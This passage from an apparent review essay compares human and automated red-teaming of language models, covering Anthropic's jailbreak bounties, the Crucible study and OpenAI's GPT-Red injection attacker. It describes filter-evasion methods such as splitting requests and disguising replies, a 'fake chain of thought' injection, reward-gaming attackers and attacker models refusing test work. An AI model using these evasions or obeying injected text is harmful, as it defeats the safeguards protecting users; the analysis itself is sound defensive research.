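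In three of the 30 pairs, the rate with the defence is 0.0%, even though Nasr and colleagues say that people defeated every challenge. They do not explain this discrepancy. Rounding could hide a few successes among thousands of submissions, and the appendix may also follow the platform's stricter rule, which required the agent to finish the user's task. A count of successes for each of the 29 scenarios would make the 100% easier to trust.

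### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters for Anthropic to stop attackers from achieving a harder goal, a universal jailbreak. This is a strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They were concerned about a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need correct answers to many questions in a row and could not check them, so one lucky answer would be of limited use.

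The system has separate filters for the user's input and the model's reply, and it can cut off a reply partway. Anthropic trained both filters on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

#### The bounty and the automated test

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 of those invited were active. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them. An answer counted if its score on a list of expected details was at least half that of answers from a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking the prototype, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

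None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six by combining several reports. One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak had exploited a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply.

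Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting flaws in the judge than by getting past the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning are known to exploit judges this way, and people paid by results evidently do too.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which makes its success less impressive. A filter that refuses this much can block attacks much more easily than one a company could use.

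Sharma and colleagues therefore built improved filters, this time for chemical weapons only, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by just 0.38 percentage points. They tested these filters with 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, made by combining published methods, attacks their staff had found, and changes such as ciphers and translation. They kept only combinations that were not in the filters' training data, and discarded prompts that did not work on a model without safety training.

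The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to less than 5%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the filters also protected against universal jailbreaks. But the test suite was static, so although some prompts were designed to defeat filters, none changed in response to what these filters did.

#### The public demonstration

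Anthropic then opened the system to the public, from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *Constitutional classifiers*, a page on an unofficial site about Anthropic's work, reports that 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts. According to this page, the system held for five days, after which four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a true universal jailbreak.

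Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* confirms that someone found one universal jailbreak, but says it happened in a bug-bounty programme. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak in the original bounty, so Anthropic probably means the demonstration.

This is weaker evidence against automated testing than it first appears. The bounty and the automated test covered different filters, and the demonstration may have used a third version, so there is no single system that people broke and the automated test did not. But no transformation in the automated suite had worked on every question, and a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that no method would.

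Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the goal itself. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this with a simple model of a weapons project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. That is reassuring if the attacker needs help with every step, but much less so if the attacker already knows eight of them, because the chance of getting the other two is 36%.

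#### What Anthropic found when it tested again

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the older design with new red teamers and a new version of the filters, then tested three new designs in the same way. They looked for what they called high-risk vulnerabilities, each a single attack that got the model to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

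| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Attackers found two general weaknesses in the older design. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its reply so that the output filter did not flag it. Each filter checked only half of the exchange. The exchange classifier fixes this by checking the reply together with the question. The two later systems do the same with less compute, by running a quick check on everything and a slower one on whatever looks suspicious.

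The attackers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours finding each of the four universal jailbreaks against the older design. This is far longer than the 30 minutes Scale AI allowed, and it suggests why most tests, which involve only short efforts, would miss them. Four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts is less than one in 170,000, while nearly one in twenty automated attempts succeeded in the 2025 test. These rates count different things, because an automated success got a single answer and a universal jailbreak opened up a whole subject. An automated test can therefore have the higher success rate and still miss the attack that matters most.

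The new systems look better, but the numbers are small. At the older design's rate, the production system's 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, the expected number is 1.7, so one or none would be unsurprising. The three new designs together had eight such vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one, so there was probably a real improvement. It is unclear which of the three is strongest. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the bounty's rewards and questions while it was running, which makes the comparison less certain.

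Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. The original bounty also produced no universal jailbreak, but people later found one in the demonstration and four more in the retest. A human test can therefore understate what other people will achieve if it stops too early or has the wrong attackers, much as an automated test can.

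### How far the human advantage went

The three cases show that a low success rate on the automated tests then in use was poor evidence that skilled or numerous people would fail. This is a narrower claim than that people are better at breaking models. It holds for a small open model with the defences of 2024, for agents running on several leading models of 2025 and, less directly, for Claude behind Anthropic's filters. The unequal conditions do little to weaken it, because a developer who relies on an automated test will still face real attackers, with whatever time, numbers and freedom they have.

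People and programs worked under different conditions in these studies. Scale AI's red teamers could hold conversations, which the programs could not do. The competition compared hundreds of people with one run of a program. Anthropic's attackers could win thousands of dollars and spend days on one idea, while the automated prompts did not change. Because each study changed several things at once, none of them shows how much of the advantage came from human skill.

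The size of people's advantage also varied with the automated attack they were compared against. It was very large over single-message attacks on LAT. Against an adaptive search program, the best of three individuals led by about two scenarios out of 29, and the other two did worse than the program. The targets and goals differed, so these results don't establish a trend, but they are what one would expect if much of the early gap came from weak programs. None of the comparisons included an attacker like GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained at a far larger scale. The strongest remaining result for people is the crowd's 29 out of 29, and nobody has reported how the search program would have done with a few hundred runs of its own.

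## Studies in which automated attackers did better than people

In two large studies, automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. In 2025, people who attacked language models with programs solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for people who typed every attack themselves. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had succeeded on 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The first study compared people who used programs with people who didn't, rather than programs with people, and the second probably compared a program's success over many tries with the success of an average human submission.

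### People with and without programs

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied the records of Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, a chatbot holds a piece of text that it has been instructed not to reveal. In some harder ones, the model can query a database or run commands, and the attacker has to get it to misuse that access. Users can type messages into a chat page or write a program to send them, and Crucible supplies sample code for this.

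The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, from February 2024 to March 2025. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but most people tried more than once. If all of one person's attempts at a challenge count as one case, 48.8% of cases ended in success. The headline rates of 69.5% and 47.6% are also shares of cases.

#### How the researchers identified automation

Users did not report whether they had automated their attacks, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the records. They divided each user's attempts into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They counted a session as automated if it had over 1,000 attempts, or over 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They labelled another 159 sessions by hand and trained a classifier on all these labels. The most predictive features were the number of attempts, the variety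 of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions the classifier had flagged as possibly automated.

A session counted as automated if either model classified it that way. Their labels often differed, with GPT-4o flagging 881 sessions and Claude 580. The final total was 868, but under the stated rule it should have been at least 881. Mulla and colleagues admit that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, and they report no error rate for the final labels.

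A more serious problem is that the labels partly measure persistence. Someone who sent three messages and lost interest counts as a failed manual attacker, and many users probably did this, since 41% never solved anything. Quick successes also count as manual, so the rule does not only favour automation, but the automated group contains few people who gave up early.

#### Eight attempts against hundreds

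Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one, but these appear to be averages per case. With 347 automated cases and about 6,280 manual ones, they give a total of about 214,200 attempts, which matches the dataset almost perfectly. They cannot be averages per session, because 868 sessions averaging 472.5 attempts would contain about 410,000, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. People who automated therefore made about 59 times as many attempts on a challenge as people who did not.

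Manual attackers solved about one challenge for every 17 attempts, while people who automated their attacks solved one for every 680. This does not show that manual attack is the better method, because a single very hard challenge took up 55,201 attempts, almost all of which failed. It is also unclear how many more challenges the manual attackers would have solved if they had made 470 attempts instead of eight.

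#### Who chose to automate

Only 5.2% of cases (347) involved any automation. (The abstract gives this percentage as a share of users, but it matches the share of cases.) In 160 of these cases, the person used only automated sessions, and 76.9% succeeded. In the other 187, the person also worked by hand, and 63.1% succeeded. The headline figure counts both groups as automated, although some successes in the mixed group may have come from manual work.

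Mulla and colleagues warn that people tend to automate the harder challenges, because there is little reason to write a program for something that takes five minutes by hand. If the people who automated had succeeded on each challenge at the manual rate reported for it, they would have solved about 48% of their cases. This is almost exactly the overall manual rate, so the choice of challenges explains practically none of the gap between automated and manual success rates.

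Skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. Automating an attack takes some programming ability and a willingness to spend time on the problem, and both would probably also help someone working by hand. To separate the effects of the program and the person, researchers would have to choose at random who could automate.

#### Where manual attackers did better

People working by hand had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges, but the samples were small. On the most popular of the five, they succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 27% for people using automation. Only about 15 people used automation on that challenge, and one more success among them would have closed the gap.

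Mulla and colleagues suggest that automation suits systematic searching, while manual attacks sometimes suit creative reasoning. In one of their examples, an automated session made 614 attempts on a chatbot connected to a database, varying its request slightly each time, and only the last attempt worked. A person would probably have given up much earlier. In another challenge, someone got the secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as part of a guessing game.

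The results for individual challenges are more mixed. Of the two challenges that involved a chatbot connected to a database, manual attackers did better on one (41% to 25%) and automation did better on the other (50% to 0%). Only about four people automated the first and about four attacked the second by hand, so neither result means much.

Manual successes were also quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. This is consistent with people writing programs only for challenges they cannot solve quickly by hand.

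Most of the targets were models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, which were already dated when the study appeared. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, the red-teaming company that built Crucible, and the company may benefit if others decide to automate more. Still, a gap of 22 percentage points on similar challenges is large, and a developer whose reference attackers type their attacks by hand may underestimate what the same people could do with a script.

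### How GPT-Red learnt to attack

On Crucible, somebody still had to think of an approach and write the program. GPT-Red comes up with its own attacks. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play against a group of defending models. According to Wallace and colleagues, each round of training has five main steps:

1. The training software selects a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a folder or sending a secret key to an outside address.
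2. It pauses the defender before the defender reads some untrusted material, such as an email or a search result, and lets GPT-Red rewrite part of that material.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes something that a real outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The defender resumes its task with the final attack in place. Both models receive their rewards, and the software updates their parameters.

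OpenAI built most of these exercises from tasks it already used to train ordinary skills, including browsing the web, managing email and programming, which gave GPT-Red a wide range of situations to practise on. In smaller experiments, an attacker that trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at breaking that defender. With self-play, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender.

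GPT-Red can also write code, such as a short program that tests many variants of a message at once instead of sending them one at a time. It has a terminal for storing and editing drafts, and a tool that runs a draft against the target and returns the response, often with feedback from a judge. OpenAI found that an attacker that revises its drafts in sequence does better than one that makes the same number of independent tries.

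### The comparison on GPT-5.1

The scenarios came from a public competition that Gray Swan AI, which developed Cygnet, ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Participants wrote text for an agent to read while it worked for someone else, and in most scenarios they had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1, which people had also attacked. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, and people succeeded on 13%.

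OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's extra training. The model did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack for each scenario and could not query the target. It did much better when it could test its drafts on the target, though not as well as GPT-Red.

#### What the 13% counts

In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues describe both figures as shares of scenarios, but their paper calls them average success rates. They don't explain how they calculated the human figure, though the competition's results rule out two possibilities.

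The 13% cannot be the per-attempt rate, which was at most 8.5% for any of the 13 models. It also cannot be collective success, because Dziemian and colleagues report that participants broke at least 35.1% of the scenarios on every model. A sample of successful attacks that the organisers collected later also rules out collective success. It included at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and 109 of them were against GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could have supplied only 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the competition's 41 scenarios, or 32%.

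The most likely remaining explanation is that 13% is the success rate of submissions. Participants could try an attack on the agent, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. Across all models, they made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648, or 12.8%, succeeded. The match with 13% may be a coincidence, since OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5.1 alone. Alternatively, OpenAI could have replayed a sample of human attacks on GPT-5.1 and counted how many worked. In either case, 13% would be the success rate of a typical human attack rather than the share of scenarios that people broke.

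GPT-5.5's result fits this explanation. Its single attack, written without any access to the target, did as well as an average submission, which is much less surprising than matching the combined efforts of a crowd would have been.

The same result suggests that much of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from repeated testing. Even without GPT-Red's special training, GPT-5.5 did far better than the human figure once it could query the target. People could test their attacks too, but if the 13% is an average over submissions, every weak submission lowered it, while GPT-Red's discarded drafts do not appear to lower its 84%.

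A fairer comparison for the 84% is the share of GPT-5.1's scenarios that at least one participant broke, which was at least 35%. GPT-Red may still have done better than the crowd, but the 13% is not evidence of that.

#### Attempts and access

The number of attempts on each side is hard to establish. GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models, most of which were attacked by between 130 and 160 people. Wallace and colleagues do not state in their text how many queries GPT-Red needed to reach 84%, though they say it kept improving with more computing time. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) repeats other researchers' advice to state the number of attempts behind every success rate. Without that number, we can't tell whether GPT-Red broke most scenarios within ten queries or needed hundreds.

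GPT-Red and the human participants could both query the target, but GPT-Red generally had better feedback on its drafts. Participants learnt the judge's verdict only after submitting an attack. GPT-Red had not seen the scenarios before, but it may have encountered GPT-5.1, because OpenAI had trained GPT-Red against a range of earlier OpenAI models. The competition hid the models' names, so participants did not know which one they were attacking.

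One possible difference would have favored the human attackers. The competition ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, while Wallace and colleagues ran the models in their robustness tests at roughly a high reasoning setting. If they also used that setting in the human comparison, GPT-Red may have had the harder target. Dziemian and colleagues found that another model, Kimi K2, resisted somewhat more attacks with reasoning turned on.

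### Limits of the GPT-Red result

OpenAI ran the comparison on its own copy of the competition. It keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, which is a sensible precaution but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

A different automated attacker provides some indirect support for OpenAI's 84%, although it does not settle how GPT-Red compares with people. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PIMiner, which records what worked in earlier attacks and uses these notes on new targets. With about ten queries per scenario, it broke GPT-5.1 in 13 of 21 scenarios (61.9%) from the same competition. PIMiner had practised on 20 other scenarios from the competition, so the test scenarios were not entirely unfamiliar, but it had none of GPT-Red's extensive training.

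The competition also suited GPT-Red because participants could place only one piece of text in front of the agent, with no longer exchange. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks, and they do not compare it with people on either. Most of the successful attacks by Scale AI's red teamers were multi-turn jailbreaks, so GPT-Red may be weakest at a kind of attack in which people had one of their largest advantages.

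It is also unclear how varied GPT-Red's successful attacks were. OpenAI judged their variety by reading them, and Damianakis and Psounis object that this leaves no way to compare GPT-Red's coverage with that of other attackers. An attacker could break 84% of scenarios with a few techniques and still miss many techniques that people would use.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red outside the competition. One target was an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked a programming agent in ten data-theft scenarios. It made about as much progress as GPT-5.5 did on the easy ones and more on the hard ones. These tests suggest that GPT-Red's skill is not limited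 to one set of scenarios, but neither included human attackers.

#### After OpenAI trained a model on the attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the copied competition fell below 4%. This rate may underestimate what people could do. GPT-5.6 had learnt to resist GPT-Red in particular, so people may now do better than GPT-Red, even if it was stronger than all of them against GPT-5.1.

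Some of OpenAI's results support this caution. Wallace and colleagues kept whole groups of tasks and some of the strongest attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. In tests with these, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the group. The tests deliberately used difficult attacks, so the results are not directly comparable with the 4%, but they show that GPT-5.6 was still vulnerable to attacks it had not trained on.

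All the human attacks from the competition failed against GPT-5.6, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success. But people had written these attacks for older models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged, so this was a static suite. Letting people attack GPT-5.6 directly and revise their failed attempts would be more informative.

### Why both sets of results can be true

The studies' results do not contradict each other, because the studies differ in so many ways. This table compares the two strongest results for people with the two strongest for automation.

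| | Scale AI, 2024 | AgentDojo competition, 2025 | Crucible, 2025 | GPT-Red, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher success | People | People as a group | People who automated | GPT-Red |
| Target | A small open model with various defences | Agents on leading models with added defences | Mostly older models, often guarding a secret | Agents on GPT-5.1, without filters |
| Human budget | Up to 30 minutes per person on each request | Up to about 500 people on each scenario | About 8 attempts per person on each challenge | Part of an open competition |
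| Automated budget | Default settings of six published attacks | One run of up to 800 queries on each scenario | About 470 attempts per person on each challenge | Repeated queries, number not stated |
| Access | Only people could hold a conversation; two programs could read the model's parameters | People saw the agent's reasoning; the program received scores | The same challenges for both | Both could query the target; GPT-Red often received token probabilities |
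| Attacker skill | Professionals against standard programs | A mixed crowd against a strong search program | Volunteers, with the more skilled probably more likely to automate | A mixed crowd against a heavily trained attacker |
| Measure | Requests broken by one to three people or by one program | Scenarios broken by anyone or by one run | Cases in which a person solved a challenge | Scenarios broken by GPT-Red; probably the share of human submissions that succeeded |

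The choice of measure alone can determine whether people or an automated attacker did better, even on a single model. In Gray Swan's competition, people made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and broke all 37 scenarios in the final results. Wang and colleagues report that PIMiner broke 76.2% of its 21 scenarios on the same model. The crowd broke a larger share of scenarios but averaged about 530 attempts on each, while PIMiner made about ten per scenario.

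With only ten attempts on each scenario, people would probably have done worse than PIMiner. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of their attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed on at most about 59% of scenarios. This estimate is rough because participants did not spread their attempts evenly and the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

Together, the results suggest that a strong automated attacker can do better than a typical person, but a large enough crowd may still break scenarios that the program misses. OpenAI could test this for GPT-Red without recruiting anyone, because Gray Swan AI gave each participating laboratory the human attacks on its own models. OpenAI would only need to publish which of GPT-5.1's scenarios people broke and GPT-Red did not.

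## Search breadth: how many different attacks are tried

The crowd that broke all 29 scenarios in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues had hundreds of members, so it could make more attempts than the search program. It could also try more kinds of attack. Volume is the number of attempts, and breadth is how widely they are spread over different tactics, such as role-play, false authority or translation into another language. A program that rewords one role-play 10,000 times has high volume but almost no breadth. Ten people who each try a different tactic once achieve more breadth with a thousandth of the attempts.

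### A tactic that the program rarely proposes

Suppose a target resists every tactic but one, and a program proposes that tactic once in 10,000 attempts on average. The chance that 800 attempts include it is 1 − 0.9999^800, or 7.7%. The program would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of trying it.

Now suppose 500 people attack the same target and 2% of people favour this tactic. On average, ten of the 500 will try it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000.

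A randomly chosen person has only a 2% chance of favouring the tactic, so the program is more likely than that person to try it. The crowd does better because its members have different habits. If all 500 favoured the same few tactics, most of them would add more attempts but no new tactics.

An attempt that uses the right tactic can still fail because of its wording. Suppose one in ten such attempts works. The program's chance of breaking the model within 800 attempts then falls to 0.8%, while the crowd's chance is still about 99.9% if each person who favours the tactic tries it ten times.

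The program makes many attempts, but nearly all of them use other tactics. If it used this tactic in 2% of its attempts, it would try it about 16 times in 800. A developer could tell the program to use the tactic, but only after learning that it exists.

### Why automated attackers narrow

#### Reward favours what already works

Reinforcement learning makes tactics that succeed in one batch of attacks more common in the next, so less successful tactics appear less often and have fewer chances to earn a reward. Suppose two tactics start out equally common, one works 20% of the time and the other 10%, and each round changes their shares in proportion to their successes. After ten rounds, the attacker uses the better one about 1,000 times as often as the other. But the rarer tactic may be the only one that works on some other target.

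Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this narrowing in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had several small attacker models make ten attempts at each of 654 goals against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply. To score diversity, they turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists differed. A second score left out the part of each list that reflected the attack's subject, so it measured mainly style.

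| Attacker | Per-attempt rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given a goal and an example for each attack | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing in style from its earlier attacks on that goal | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

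The attacker rewarded only for success nearly always got flagged replies, but its attacks had almost no variety. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the replies fulfilled the specific goals it had been given, its success rate was 0%. It had found a way to get flagged replies regardless of the goal, and nothing in its reward encouraged it to do more.

The last attacker in the table earned a reward for how much each new attack differed from the most similar one it had already tried. Training multiplied this by the reward for success, so an attack had to be both new and successful to earn much. Training also penalized length, because the attacker could otherwise appear diverse by adding arbitrary text.

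If we count only the best of the ten attempts at each goal, the success-only attacker and the attackers with a diversity reward all reached 100%. A developer who saw only this success within a budget could not tell that one attacker used little more than a single method.

Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks in the third row looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher diversity scores. Results also varied a lot between training runs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on an attacker's history encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues.

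#### Language models repeat familiar patterns

The search program that Nasr and colleagues built prompted a language model to improve on earlier attempts but did not train it, so the same mechanism cannot explain the program's limits. Drawing on what it had already learned, the model tried ciphers and other encodings, several languages, unusual formats such as poems and computer code, and disguises such as fake system logs. That is a fairly wide range, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategies, only ones already in the literature or on the internet. They judged this "at a glance", without classifying the attacks systematically.

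The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, which was probably only about 12 to 25 rounds, since it generated eight candidates per round. Where it succeeded, it usually did so early, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence.

The search may have levelled off because the program's pool of attempts filled up with variations on the highest-scoring ones. Nasr and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping several separate pools and saving the best attack in each of many categories. But the categories were based on an attack's length and diversity, so attacks in different categories could still use the same tactic. The remaining scenarios may also have resisted every attack the model could write. In that case, more queries would not have helped, even if the program had spread them well over familiar tactics.

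A simpler search algorithm did about as well in most settings. This suggests that changing how the program sorts its attempts may matter less than changing which attacks it can generate.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker narrowed its search more obviously. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, it began with simple prompts that failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, quickly refined them and converged on one precise attack. This is an efficient way to prove that a defence can be broken, but it shows little about how many other ways there are to break it.

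#### Some attacker models refuse

An attacker model with safety training may decline to attack, so Beutel and colleagues started from a model without it. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker also had no safety training.

Testers who use commercial models may not have that option. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of Dreadnode, the company behind Crucible, said his team's agent, which chooses attacks from a library and runs them, sometimes refused because the underlying model classified the tester's goal as harmful. Leading models were especially likely to refuse to help test sensitive subjects, such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. For a study of Meta's open model Llama Scout, the team therefore used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge.

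When the attacker model refuses to write attacks, its refusals can leave gaps in testing on the subjects where a successful attack would do the most harm. If a tester counts these refusals as failed attempts, they also lower the measured success rate and make the target look safer than it is.

The Llama Scout study also shows that a large number of attacks can make a test look broader than it is. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals and succeeded 85% of the time. It ran about ten attacks per goal, using only three attack methods and five ways of transforming the text. Dheekonda said that skilled people still do better where there are few earlier attacks to draw on. This is only an opinion, because his team had not formally compared the agent with human experts, but his company has little commercial reason to understate what its agent can do.

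### The rising cost of each new discovery

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in about half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, testers would have to multiply the number of machines for each additional bug, instead of adding a fixed number. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one takes longer.

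Each new tactic can take far more attempts to find than the last. Suppose a program uses one tactic once in every 10 attempts on average, a second once in every 100, a third once in every 1,000 and a fourth once in every 10,000. Finding all four would take about a thousand times as many attempts as finding the first, and a fifth tactic, ten times rarer than the fourth, would take about 100,000 attempts. A developer who runs the program for twice as long will mostly see more of the tactics it has already used.

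The comparison is imperfect because Böhme and Falk's rule assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. *UltraFuzz* (2020), a study of fuzzers that share their work, questions the rule even for ordinary software, reporting that adding machines sped up its search by more than their number would predict. A language model that generates attacks can also change its approach when given new instructions or when training rewards different attacks, which could make a rare tactic common.

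*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a mathematical model to explore how much such a change might matter. In the model, every tester finds new software flaws more slowly over time, but more creative testers slow down less, so they eventually find more flaws than faster but less creative ones. The simplest fuzzers find practically nothing new after a few months, while the other testers are still finding flaws ten years later. These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure how creative any particular attacker is.

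### The case of the fake chain of thought

The best evidence that programs can find new tactics comes from GPT-Red. In its announcement, OpenAI writes that an early version found a new class of direct prompt injection, which OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker imitates this reasoning in text that it controls, and the target treats the text as its own earlier conclusions. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 after OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red.

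GPT-Red's training may explain the range of attacks it found. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw that once the defender learned to resist one strategy, the attacker succeeded less often until it found another. Self-play therefore removes the reward for repeating whatever worked first. Simple attempts to override the system prompt appeared early in training, and fake chains of thought appeared only later.

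In a note added after publication, MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that an unconnected team devised a very similar attack, chain-of-thought forgery, at around the same time as OpenAI. The team's attack was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in one of its open models. OpenAI told the magazine that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and OpenAI updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work. The team's paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), tests the attack on several OpenAI models that had almost always resisted standard jailbreak tests.

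Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim that it was first, because GPT-Red is private and a blog post shows only when the other team published. But the order matters little for judging automated tests. If GPT-Red found the attack independently, it went beyond the tactics people had published, which the search program apparently did not. The other team's discovery also makes the result more useful to a developer, because it means GPT-Red found something real people would try.

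It is still only one tactic, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to publicise it. MIT Technology Review reports that people can still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. One of GPT-Red's creators described it as extremely persistent in "drilling down into an attack that it has discovered", which is closer to depth than to breadth. OpenAI also gives GPT-Red attacks that people have invented and asks for all the variations, so in these cases the new idea comes from people.

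Wallace and colleagues found some evidence that their attacker's attacks varied. They trained an early attacker against nine defending models, then tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Some of these attacks failed, so the attacker was not relying on a single attack that worked everywhere. But two versions of the same tactic can succeed on different models, so the test does not show how many tactics the attacker had.

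The paper's appendix presents eight attacks as random examples, and at least three of them imitate the target's own reasoning, which suggests that GPT-Red may use some tactics more often than others. Eight examples are far too few to estimate how often it uses this one, but OpenAI could sort a larger sample by tactic and publish the counts.

### Separating breadth from the number of attackers

None of the studies described so far separates the effect of breadth from that of having more attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the crowd probably had more tactics than the search program, but it also made more attempts and started fresh more often, and any of these could explain its lead. Beutel and colleagues compared attackers whose attacks varied to different degrees, but did not test whether the more varied attackers found more of the failures that people find.

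The closest evidence comes from people looking for bugs in ordinary software. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco et al., 2020) reports that teams were more effective when they searched breadth-first. This supports trying many different attacks, but language models may have different kinds of weaknesses, and an automated attacker does not work like a team of people.

To test the effect of breadth directly, a developer could give the same attack program 800 attempts in a single run, then in eight separate runs of 100, and then in eight runs of 100 with instructions to use a different tactic in each. If the separate runs broke more scenarios than the single run, fresh starts would matter. If assigning the tactics broke even more, the extra successes would come from breadth, because the number of runs and attempts would be the same.

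Researchers could make the same comparison with people. From a competition's records, they could form equal-sized groups of attackers, some whose members used similar tactics and some whose members' tactics differed. They could then count the scenarios each group broke in the same number of attempts. The groups would have to be matched for skill, since better attackers may also know more tactics.

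## Adaptivity: learning from the target's responses

Two attackers who know the same tactics and make the same number of attempts can get very different results if only one learns from the target's responses. Suppose a model is guarding a four-digit PIN. An attacker who guesses 14 different numbers has a 0.14% chance of including the right one. But if the attacker can get the model to answer yes-or-no questions about the PIN, 14 questions are enough to identify it, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining numbers and 2^14 is more than 10,000. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red learnt to extract a PIN with this kind of search.

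### Five kinds of adaptation

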